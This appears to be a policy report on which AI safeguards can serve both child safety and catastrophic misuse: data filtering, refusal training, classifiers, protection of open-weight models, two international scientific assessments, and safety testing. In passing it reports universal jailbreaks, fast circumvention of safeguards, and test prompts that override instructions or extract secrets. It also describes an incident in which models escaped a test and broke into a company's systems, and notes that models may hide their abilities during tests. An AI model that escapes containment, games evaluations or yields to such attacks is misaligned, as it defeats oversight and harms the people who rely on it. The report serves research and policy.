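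Removing CSAM from the training data does not by itself stop an image model from producing it, because these models can combine concepts they learned separately. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to merge the two. Developers therefore have to consider removing lawful material as well. According to Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety*, the company also excludes adult sexual content from its training data.

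In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the other option, removing images of children from the training data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for CSAM. The best of more than 20 automated detectors found 94 percent of the children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions of images. After filtering, a user needed at most 12 prompts to get a child wearing glasses with high probability, although the children looked at least six years older than those from an unfiltered model. Filtering also made the models worse at drawing playgrounds and young women.

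O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for biology because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, and a model that has never read those documents lacks the knowledge. Toxic language and willingness to go along with a harmful request are general tendencies that don't depend on precise knowledge. Two earlier studies had found that models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results on images, because what a child looks like is common knowledge. It also implies that filtering will do little to stop a chatbot from having sexual conversations with children, which require no special facts.

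The biology result has limits too. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model knows facts, but not whether it could guide someone through an experiment. The filtered models also answered well when the testers gave them a passage containing the answer, and a chatbot with web search might find such a passage itself. The user could probably find it too, though, so the model may add little help.

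Newer methods try to remove dangerous knowledge with less damage to a model's other knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads, instead of whole documents. This suppressed medical knowledge, their stand-in for a dangerous subject, equally well and did less harm to useful abilities. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine biology knowledge to one part of a model and then delete that part. This method handles wrongly labelled documents better than filtering does. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated normal training with steps that push the model away from medical text. Restoring the medical knowledge in their billion-parameter model took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

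Methods that confine knowledge within a model or push the model away from it require the unwanted material during training. A company can lawfully hold biology papers for this purpose, but generally not CSAM, so child-safety teams cannot simply adopt these methods.

### Refusal training

Refusal training teaches a language model to turn down harmful requests, usually by training it on examples of requests and suitable replies. It comes closest of all the safeguards to addressing every harm with one implementation.

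The best evidence on whether the same safeguards work against each harm comes from *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 61 configurations of models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) on prompts from 18 categories of harm, including theft, weapons and discrimination. Configurations that refused one kind of request generally refused the others. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden causes behind many results, and found that the strongest factor was 7.37 times as large as the next. They had required a ratio of at least 3 to treat safety as a single ability. On a second collection of prompts the ratio was only 3.31, which they call borderline.

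The same pattern could appear if careful developers trained separately against each harm and careless ones against none. But Zhang and colleagues cite other research that found a single signal inside models that largely controls refusal, which makes a shared mechanism more likely.

If one safeguard covers many harms, a single attack that defeats it can allow many of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work for a range of harmful requests. The institute had found at least one in every system it had tested.

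A safeguard shared between harms still needs examples of each one. Engineers can lawfully write malware samples and train a model to refuse requests for them, as leading laboratories do. Kale and colleagues consider inventing prompts for sexual extortion more doubtful, both ethically and legally, and warn that testers' prompts may not resemble those of offenders. A joint team could therefore run the training, but would still depend on child-protection specialists for much of its content.

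### Why safeguards weaken across languages

If models refuse all harmful requests through one mechanism, a language in which it works badly should weaken protection against every harm at once. Zhang and colleagues investigated where this loss of protection comes from. They gave all 61 configurations the same 315 prompts in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Javanese, and repeated each prompt ten times, collecting 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and two of the researchers checked 300 of its grades and mostly agreed with them (kappa between 0.80 and 0.83).

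A simple failure rate cannot tell whether a model is unsafe in general, the prompt is hard, or something goes wrong in a particular language. The researchers therefore used item response theory, which examiners use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question. It gives the probability of a safe answer as:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the model's general ability to answer safely, and δ adjusts that ability for the language.
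- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole.
- τ is any further difficulty that this prompt has in this language.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.
- σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 did worst in English, including all those of Grok and DeepSeek, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. This contradicts the common view that protection simply declines as a language becomes rarer in training data. Across its 16 configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0 percent of the English prompts and 12.3 percent of the Bengali ones. A check found incomprehension in only 2.2 percent of the answers, so misunderstanding alone does not explain the lower Bengali rate. Many configurations are the same model with a different randomness setting,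 so the 22 are not independent cases. However, 22 of 53 configurations were also weakest in English on the second collection of prompts.

Poor translation explains only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, the difficulty specific to one prompt in one language, but it caused some of the extreme cases. For example, a prompt about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it. Native speakers examined 30 prompts that had perfect translations but extreme values of τ. In 12 of them, they found an idea that was foreign to the culture or a request that sounded less threatening in it. The sample is too small to show how much culture matters in general.

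Of the prompts compared, 44 percent were harder in Javanese than in the English original and 34 percent were harder in Swahili, against 17 to 27 percent in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were more common for physical subjects such as theft and weapons than for abstract ones such as discrimination. Answers in rarer languages also varied more between attempts. The joint government exercise could not detect this variation because it used a single run per language.

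A common cause therefore explains only part of the language gap. Better refusals in a language where a model is weak should help against several harms, but a team that confirms the improvement only with prompts about weapons still does not know how the model answers a child who describes abuse. Zhang and colleagues cannot yet explain why some models are weakest in English.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

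Developers also place classifiers around a finished model to block harmful requests and answers that refusal training has missed. They can use the same system to stop messages, record them and handle complaints for every type of harm, but the classifiers are often specialised. The UK AI Security Institute found that developers design some of them for one category of misuse, which leaves the model much easier to misuse in other categories.

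Biological misuse has received the most attention. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts got past the biological safeguards of one in 10 minutes and needed more than seven hours for the other. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much easier to get past. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort and money developers put into them, and adds that misuse may be easier to block when few legitimate requests resemble it. The comparison groups all non-biological requests together, so it gives no separate result for child safety, but it does show that safeguards can improve for one harm and still be weak for others.

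Child safety teams can use image fingerprints, a tool that biology lacks. OpenAI compares image uploads across all its products with fingerprints from NCMEC's Take It Down programme, and exempts only customers who meet strict requirements. Fingerprints are of little use against a dangerous laboratory method, which anyone can reword, so developers need a classifier that assesses what the text means. They can test such a classifier on invented examples and ask biologists to grade the results. Kale and colleagues note that most organisations have no access to real examples of child sexual abuse material, and those that do have no public benchmark.

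False alarms are a problem for both harms. When the material is rare, most of what even a fairly accurate classifier flags will be innocent, as happened with Amazon's scan. But the false alarms affect different people. A biology filter may block a student or a vaccine researcher, while a child-safety filter may block a doctor with a medical photograph of a child. Gaps in language coverage also affect both harms, since a classifier that handles fewer languages than the model it protects can miss harmful content on any subject.

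### Account monitoring and access limits

Account monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over time and lets a company suspend people who repeatedly try to misuse a model. Both harms require the same records and power to close accounts, but the decisions differ. OpenAI reports every upload or request involving child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and bans the account immediately. A single question about a virus rarely justifies a ban, so an analyst has to look for a suspicious pattern and know enough biology to recognise one. Staff who review abuse imagery also risk trauma and need support that most security analysts do not.

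Access limits reserve a risky ability for people with a good reason to use it, as when a company releases cyber features only to vetted security researchers. They suit knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, but make little sense for abuse imagery, which no group of customers has a lawful reason to generate. Child safety relies instead on age limits, which keep children away from unsuitable products. OpenAI lists them for ChatGPT among its child-safety measures.

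Guarding against either harm requires limits on who may retrain a closed model, one whose developer keeps the parameters private. Some companies sell customers retraining as a service. Retraining can weaken safeguards of every kind, so one set of rules for these customers could cover both harms.

### Protecting open-weight models

Most of these safeguards stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters). Users can then cheaply remove the refusals and switch off the classifiers. The developer has no accounts to monitor and cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. This is already a problem for child safety because, according to Kale and colleagues, most AI-generated abuse material comes from open models.

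Creţu and colleagues propose a way to state how much protection remains. A model is secure against a particular attack if:

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time needed to modify the model, t₂ is the time needed to generate and check one image, and Q is the number of attempts needed to succeed with a chosen probability. The developer chooses t_max, the length of time the model should resist misuse, such as 20 years. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 1 percent, 299 attempts give a 95 percent chance of success.

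A closed model can be secure because Q, the number of attempts an attacker needs, is very large. An attacker with an open model can modify it first, after which few attempts are needed. An open model's security therefore depends almost entirely on t₁, the time that modification takes, which should be close to the time needed to train a new model. For image models, Creţu and colleagues found that t₁ was far too short. A modest amount of retraining cancelled the protection from filtering, and retraining could restore a missing concept even when the filter had been perfect.

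The same reasoning applies to biology, where O'Brien and colleagues measured something close to t₁. Their filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biology text, while earlier defences failed within several hundred steps. They concede that 10,000 steps takes little computation for an attacker who can already retrain a model. They expect finding suitable text to be harder, since the research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Adding a second defence that disrupts how the model processes dangerous material helped against some attacks, but no combination withstood retraining by an attacker who also supplied the missing information.

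Offenders who make child abuse imagery face no such obstacle, because they already retrain open image models on abuse material in their possession. Delay also helps less here. If safeguards keep a dangerous biological ability out of general reach for some months, governments can use the time to prepare, but offenders are already mass-producing abuse imagery. Safer new models do not remove the older ones from circulation. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) points out that many older models whose developers never filtered out CSAM are still easy to obtain.

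Much of the protection therefore has to come from others. Websites that host models can remove those built for abuse. Some already block files whose fingerprints appear on a shared list, although a small change to a file prevents an exact match. Durable watermarks can help police tell a synthetic image from a photograph of a child who needs rescue. Hosting sites could use the same removal procedure for models retrained to help with weapons, but they would need different experts to recognise them.

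### Which safeguards can be shared

One implementation of a safeguard can often protect against both present harms and catastrophic misuse when it controls the model or the account, but much less often when it has to recognise the harm.

| Safeguard | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Partly shared | The pipeline is the same; the reference lists, the cost of mistakes and the lawful users differ |
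| Refusal training | Shared for chatbots | Models seem to refuse most harms through one mechanism, though each harm needs its own examples |
| Repairing weak languages | Partly shared | General improvements help everywhere, but some gaps affect only certain prompts |
| Fingerprint checks on uploads | Specific to child safety | They find known images, while anyone can reword dangerous text |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Partly shared | The blocking system is common; each classifier needs its own data and experts |
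| Account monitoring | Partly shared | Records and bans are common; the evidence needed for a ban and the recipient of a report differ |
| Access for vetted users | Specific to catastrophic misuse | Biologists and security researchers have lawful uses; customers have none for CSAM |
| Age limits | Specific to child safety | They protect children as users and do not stop an adult attacker |
| Limits on retraining closed models | Shared | Retraining can weaken safeguards against either harm |
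| Filtering to protect open-weight models | Mainly catastrophic misuse | Missing scientific knowledge is hard to restore; image models regain missing concepts easily |
| Removing harmful models from hosting sites | Partly shared | The removal procedure is common; recognising the model takes different experts |

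## Writing the scientific assessment as one report or two

Policymakers choosing among these safeguards need to know how serious each harm is and how well the remedies work. Governments turn to scientific assessments for this, and AI now has two large international ones. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. Both cover some present harms and some catastrophic misuse, so they offer evidence on what happens when experts assess the two together.

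### What an assessment has to settle

An assessment needs a scope, authors, a standard of evidence, a timetable and a rule about what governments may change. These choices involve trade-offs. A wide scope interests more countries, but it requires more kinds of expert and gives them more to disagree about. Governments find it harder to ignore a text they have approved, but approval takes time, and negotiators may soften the findings.

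The hardest part of covering both kinds of harm in one report is choosing a standard of evidence. If the writers accept only counted cases and peer-reviewed studies, they can write confidently about abuse imagery but will have little to say about biological weapons, where much of the evidence comes from tests that companies run and partly keep secret. If they also accept company tests and forecasts, they can cover weapons, but they have to make clear that the chapters rely on very different kinds of evidence.

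The evidence dilemma, between acting too early and waiting too long, is therefore much sharper for some harms than for others. Bengio and colleagues wrote their report to help policymakers through it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls the dilemma serious but not insurmountable and lists three ways to ease it: harder tests that require a model to carry out a task, methods for examining a model's inner workings, and monitoring of real use after release, including databases of incidents. Monitoring helps most with harms that happen often. Assessing the risk of a rare catastrophe depends mainly on the first two, and the panel warns that models may recognise a test and hide what they can do.

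The two assessments made the following choices.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose AI, and the risks that arise at the frontier of its abilities | AI outside the military, mainly general-purpose systems; benefits as well as risks |
| Authors | A chair and a team of more than 30 | 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed and who serve in a personal capacity |
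| Evidence | Existing research; specialists, companies and civil society groups comment on drafts | Existing research; the members reached a "broad consensus" |
| Timing | About once a year (January 2025, February 2026) | Once a year, with short briefs in between |
| Role of governments | Commissioned the series and nominate advisers, who give technical feedback only | Created the panel and appointed its members, but do not approve its findings |

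### How the safety report divides its space

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, by which they mean effects on jobs and human autonomy. Malicious use includes criminal content, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Judging by the table of contents, cyberattacks get about seven pages, as do biological and chemical risks. The section on AI-generated content and criminal activity, the natural place for abuse imagery, gets about five pages and also covers scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent. Loss of control has the longest section, at about eight pages. No heading in the chapter on risks mentions children or languages, so readers concerned with either have to look in sections on other subjects.

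Bengio and colleagues do not allot space to each harm according to the strength of the evidence. They consider criminal uses of AI-generated content well documented, though they find little systematic data on how common or severe these uses are. Their evidence on cyberattacks includes AI companies' own analyses of real operations, while their main new evidence on biological weapons is only that developers could not rule out a danger. Giving the more uncertain subject more space is defensible because it takes more explaining, but a minister who judged each harm's importance by its page count would draw the wrong conclusion.

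The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities. They reasoned that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN panel's work. Emerging risks may already be harming people, so the new scope can still include some present harms.

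A report focused on frontier models suits some present harms badly, however. It will tend to cover abuse imagery when a new model makes it worse, but omit the damage that older open models keep doing. It will also tend to omit unreliable answers in Telugu or Tigrinya, because they occur where models fall short of the frontier.

### What the UN panel covers

The panel's July report covers more subjects than the safety report in far less space, with about 40 pages before the references compared with nearly 150. It opens with eight findings that cut across subjects, followed by short chapters on seven domains. One domain combines security with environmental effects, and another combines child safety with culture, languages and personal autonomy.

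The panel adds most on language. Developers train and test models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, although more than 1,000 have the social, digital and data foundations that useful AI would need. Recent studies find that the gap between the dominant languages and the rest is not narrowing. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. The panel concludes that AI is not ready for high-stakes use in such settings unless people adapt, restrict and test it for the local language and culture.

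The panel also connects language with misuse. Safeguards may fail to recognise local forms of crime, such as an East African scam that runs through mobile payments. The panel states, less convincingly, that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. This is true of some models, but Zhang and colleagues found others that gave unsafe answers most readily in English.

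The panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their pictures turned into sexualised deepfakes. That figure is not comparable with the IWF's much smaller count for 2025, because it estimates victims, while the IWF counts files that reached a hotline. The panel also discusses companion chatbots that have reinforced suicidal thoughts, and talking toys that may displace the human contact small children need. It calls for legal incentives to make systems safer rather than a ban on children's use of AI, which would deprive them of educational and medical benefits. It also notes that many AI governance frameworks do not explicitly consider children.

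The chapter's main takeaway loosely describes AI-generated abuse material as "increasing exponentially", but in the IWF's count for 2025 only the videos multiplied. The panel cites the IWF's figure for 2025 in an earlier chapter but doesn't compare it with the year before.

The panel covers catastrophic misuse unevenly. It discusses cyberattacks in detail, with an account of Anthropic's model Mythos. In April 2026, an advanced model found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from between 20 and 30 in 2025 to 423 that April. The panel explains that attackers and defenders can use the same skill, and that developers responded by limiting access to selected organisations.

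Biological weapons, by contrast, get a clause in that account and one entry in a list of evidence gaps. In the entry, the panel says that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and use engineered organisms, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. This may be an honest statement of the science, but it gives a government almost nothing to plan with, while the safety report has seven pages on the subject.

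The General Assembly also restricted the panel to the non-military domain, which the panel takes to exclude military chemical and biological misuse. The assessment would therefore not cover a government that used AI to develop a weapon for its armed forces, although the casualties could be as high as in any attack by a private group.

A broad report could make up for its thin chapters by showing where different harms have the same cause. The panel does this only partly, so covering the harms in one report did not by itself produce a joint analysis. The panel notes that offenders retrain open models on abuse material, that retraining can remove safeguards in general, and that people can use open models to generate malware. But it makes these points separately, under children's rights, the unequal distribution of AI, and open-source development, and readers have to connect them.

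### The case for two tracks

In August 2024, before the UN panel existed, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single institution could do the whole assessment. Their paper drew on a July workshop run by an Oxford research group and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They praised the safety report, then available only as an interim version, but pointed out that it covered only risks and only general-purpose AI, that just a few dozen mostly wealthy countries had taken part, and that it had no means of using classified or proprietary data.

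They saw three conflicts that a single report could not escape:

- **Scope.** A report confined to the dangers of advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing the technology's benefits, and without their support the findings might lead to little action. A report on everything would move slowly, and countries such as the United Kingdom and the United States might object that it diluted the discussion of risk.
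- **Evidence.** Official assessments traditionally rely on peer-reviewed papers and government data. Important AI research often appears outside peer review, and companies hold much of the latest information about what their models can do. Judging such material takes skilled scientists who are free to work fast.
- **Legitimacy.** Governments accept findings more readily when they have helped to draft them, but their involvement slows the work and brings politics into it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has 195 governments approve its summaries line by line. A full cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused it of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise.

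Pouget and colleagues proposed dividing the work between two bodies according to what each does best. The United Nations would run a process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists produce a report on a wide range of risks and benefits every few years. A separate group of independent scientists would report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. The two bodies would share advisers and hold joint events, perhaps under a formal agreement. Neither would have to wait for the other, and the UN would not rely on the independent report as its only source about advanced AI. If only one process were possible, they thought a UN-led scientific report would be the most viable.

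This plan divides the assessment by kind of AI and kind of author, so it would not separate present harms from catastrophic misuse. General-purpose models can produce abuse imagery and might help with a biological weapon, so both belong in the annual report, and the UN could cover both as well. In this report's terms, the proposal is a mixed arrangement with deliberate overlap.

Company secrets would be a problem for either report. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the AI safety institutes, receive data from developers and then filter, combine and anonymise it before publication. These intermediaries would matter most for catastrophic misuse, because hotlines already publish totals for abuse imagery. But a total or an average can hide the detail that makes a biological result alarming.

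The paper's reasoning draws on other fields, such as climate, biodiversity and radiation. It could not compare broad and narrow assessments of AI because hardly any existed at the time, though there are now two.

### What governments built

Both tracks exist, but the UN's differs from the plan. Scientists write the panel's annual reports, which do not need government approval. The closest precedent that Pouget and colleagues examined is the UN committee on atomic radiation. The General Assembly appoints its scientists, and governments can review its drafts but not veto them. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI less well because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economics. They feared that a purely scientific UN process would dilute the discussion of risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

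The fear of dilution seems to have been half right, since the July report covers cyberattacks fully but has only a few lines on biological weapons. Legitimacy is harder to judge after a few months. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the July report was meant to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Panel says its next annual report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027. The first report came out on 1 July, so delegations had less than a week to read it.

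A more encouraging sign came in September, when the panel published a brief on AI agents. The UN Secretary-General supported it the same day, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, and 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. But the brief probably did not persuade those countries to sign, since they did so on the day it appeared and the leaders of Finland and Norway had led the work on the declaration.

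The independent report has kept its form but has not found the permanent host that Pouget and colleagues wanted. They compared three candidates: the network of AI safety institutes, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the International Science Council. None rated well on all of competence, independence, resistance to political disputes and global membership. Pouget and colleagues had accepted British leadership as a stopgap, but staff of the UK AI Security Institute still ran most of the 2026 edition's secretariat, together with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

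The two tracks also share people. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa of the Philippines. At least two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report. This overlap makes coordination easy, and the narrowing of the safety report shows that coordination can work. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy and environmental effects, which the UN panel covers. They also dropped copyright, which the panel mentions only in passing, so even well-coordinated reports can leave a subject largely uncovered.

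Shared people and sources also make the reports less independent of each other. The panel cites the safety report repeatedly, including on the evidence dilemma, the risks of losing control of AI and the weakness of current governance. The same warning in both reports therefore does not amount to two separate opinions. Pouget and colleagues had cautioned that relying too heavily on the independent report might lead countries that felt excluded from it to also reject the UN's findings.

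### Whether a broad panel is too slow

Speed was one of the main reasons for a second track, and the September brief is the first test of that track's speed. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Monroy (2026) recounts in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*. By 26 August OpenAI had released a technical report, which Constantin (2026) covered in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The panel published its brief on 21 September, two months after the disclosure and less than four weeks after the technical report. A process that needed line-by-line approval from governments could hardly have produced a brief that quickly.

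The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI managed this by narrowing the task. Its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, concerns a single incident and draws on disclosures by the two companies, wider research, and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations, though it offers practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. The panel also published it in an advance, unedited version. This suggests that a broad body can write a short report on one subject quickly, but it does not show that a full report on every subject could keep pace with AI.

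The brief also does not show how quickly the panel can assess either of the harms that a combined process most needs to compare. The models in the incident acted without a malicious user, so this was not misuse. In July the panel said it planned a brief on AI and child safety, but after the September release its publications page listed only the July report and the brief on agents. Evidence on child safety is scattered among hotlines, police forces and court cases in many countries, so collecting it may take longer than reading two companies' accounts of one incident.

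Haste can also affect the wording. In the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI distinguishes what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable systems, and it does not predict a severe loss of control. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), puts the conclusion more dramatically: "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". News reports repeated that line. A government that saw only the headlines would have struggled to tell how much of the warning rested on evidence and how much was a judgement about the future.

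### The panel's independence and its priorities

A week after the July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* why anyone should trust the panel's choices. The panel's funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that originated in technology wealth. The panel had published neither the amounts and conditions of the funding nor its members' declarations of interest. The critics say this is not evidence of improper influence, but they want the panel to follow bodies such as the European Medicines Agency, which puts each expert's disclosures in a searchable database.

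Tucker and colleagues also note that the panel is inconsistent in its use of evidence. The panel warns that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, yet it takes many of its claims about AI's abilities from developers or organisations close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this. The problem affects catastrophic misuse more than child safety, where many of the figures come from independent hotlines.

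Another complaint is that the panel hides its disagreements. Its mandate is to record both scientific consensus and disagreement, but the July report offers a broad consensus and a note that no member has to endorse every point. The 2024 interim version of the safety report was slightly more open, in that Ireland's representative on the advisory panel published a short dissent calling the general tone "excessively negative".

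The criticism most relevant to combining harms is about the panel's priorities. Tucker and colleagues think the panel emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, treats the widespread harms of existing systems much more thinly, and so reflects the research interests of some of its best-known members. The July report only partly supports this. Six of its eight general findings deal with subjects such as concentrated ownership, unequal access, languages, disinformation and human rights, and biological weapons get far less space than any of these. But the panel's web page presents the gap between AI's abilities and current safeguards as the central warning, and the panel chose loss of control for its first brief. The critics are right that the panel has not explained how it selected and ranked its subjects.

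The September press release answers part of the criticism, although it doesn't mention the article. It says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. If the panel works this way in practice, it avoids line-by-line approval by governments, which Tucker and colleagues regard as the IPCC's most serious problem. The release does not address donors or members' interests. It also describes a secretariat under a senior UN official that gives "substantive support" when the panel asks for it, which is less than the firewall the critics want. In July the panel had said it was ready to take on new tasks from member states, so governments may still influence what it studies even if they cannot change its findings.

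The critics have connections too. According to the article's disclosures, Dignum was a member of the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

Tucker and colleagues propose that the panel publish its method for weighing evidence and choosing priorities, keep records of its deliberations, state disagreements openly, have a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pool its funding so that no donor is tied to a particular output. Any scientific assessment would gain from these measures, but a method for choosing priorities matters most for a broad one. Specialists who write only about biological risk never have to decide whether children should come first. A panel that covers both makes that decision each time it divides up its pages or picks the subject of its next brief, and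 scientific expertise alone cannot settle it. If there were two reports, the governments paying for them would still face the decision when they divided the money.

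## Testing models for each harm

Both scientific assessments take much of their evidence from tests that other people designed and ran. Testers go through roughly the same stages for every harm: they choose a threat, write test items, recruit graders, run the model and report the results. One laboratory can do all of this for several harms, but how much work it can reuse varies by stage.

### Choosing the threat

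Testers first decide who might cause the harm, what that person can already do, and what kind of answer from the model counts as a failure. A laboratory can list and review all threats together, but it can't use the same definition of failure for all of them.

A single benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models, can apply different standards to different harms. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association with members from industry and academia. The benchmark covers twelve hazards, including child sexual exploitation and "indiscriminate weapons", which include biological, chemical and nuclear ones. An answer can describe how people have made or used such a weapon and still pass, as long as it does not enable or encourage anyone to make one. An answer that describes the sexual abuse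 of a child fails because the description is itself harmful, whatever the reader does next.

AILuminate also has a category for advice on health, law, money and elections, but graders check only whether an answer contains a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to see a professional, not whether the advice is true. A model that gave the wrong dose in Telugu and added a disclaimer would pass. Testing multilingual reliability therefore requires a separate set of questions with known answers.

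For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the obvious measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. For weapons, refusals matter less than uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people could already do without it. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, makes measuring uplift the goal of testing for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Uplift would be an unacceptable standard for child safety, because a company could then excuse an image generator that produces CSAM by pointing out that offenders can already get the same pictures from free open models.

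### Writing the test items

The best example of shared test-writing is the joint multilingual exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, whose results were published in June 2025. Vij and colleagues started from 699 English prompts. Of these, 400 came from AILuminate, 48 came from a Japanese collection on private and sensitive information, and 251 were attempts to override a model's instructions or extract secrets such as passwords. The participating institutes translated the prompts into nine other languages, using both human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. The often-quoted figure of over 6,000 prompts counts each translation as a separate prompt.

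A laboratory can reuse such a translation team for almost any harm, but the team also has to edit and adapt the prompts. The Canadian institute found that software translating into Cantonese kept producing Mandarin, so a native speaker had to edit the translations heavily. One prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright infringement in Canada, because the copyright had expired there. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting each prompt to the local culture and law, which makes the work slower and the results harder to compare between languages.

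The exercise used AILuminate prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. It left out the prompts on child exploitation and weapons, although AILuminate's official set had 1,000 of each. Including either subject would have been awkward because the project published its prompts.

MLCommons keeps two sets of 12,000 prompts. Developers can practise on one, a tenth of which is public, while the official set stays confidential so that nobody can train a model to pass it. This arrangement protects the test for every hazard. A serious weapons test must also protect the public, since an attacker may learn something from a detailed question about a laboratory method. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translators, translation software and grading platforms add places where such material can leak. American export rules on military and dual-use technology may also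 restrict who can see a test question, and in which country. A laboratory might therefore be free to send a fraud prompt to a Kiswahili speaker in Nairobi but need legal advice before sending the same person a biology prompt.

### Testing for abuse imagery within the law

The main legal danger in testing for CSAM is the output, because testers who get an image generator to produce abuse imagery have themselves created illegal material. The first version of AILuminate avoided this problem by testing only text. MLCommons also prepared a pilot for image generators with 774 prompts, all aimed at sexually explicit content or violence.

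The UK government explained in a policy paper that the law had left developers unable to tell when their safeguards failed or to check that a repair had worked. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences. The testers could examine whether someone built or adapted a system to produce prohibited material, and whether people could use an ordinary system to produce it. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers.

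The regulations may set conditions, make it a crime to break them, and charge fees to recover the government's costs. The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but testers are protected only once regulations exist and the minister has authorised them. The Act also makes it a crime to make or possess a generator designed for child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. That offence was not yet in force when the testing power began.

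Section 111 permits testing but does not require developers to do it. Some campaigners wanted the plan to go further when the government announced it, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The defence covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent as well as CSAM, according to Hanson (2025) in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. One authorised laboratory could therefore test for several kinds of illegal imagery under one scheme. The scheme covers no weapons offences, so the laboratory would have to arrange any testing for biological misuse separately.

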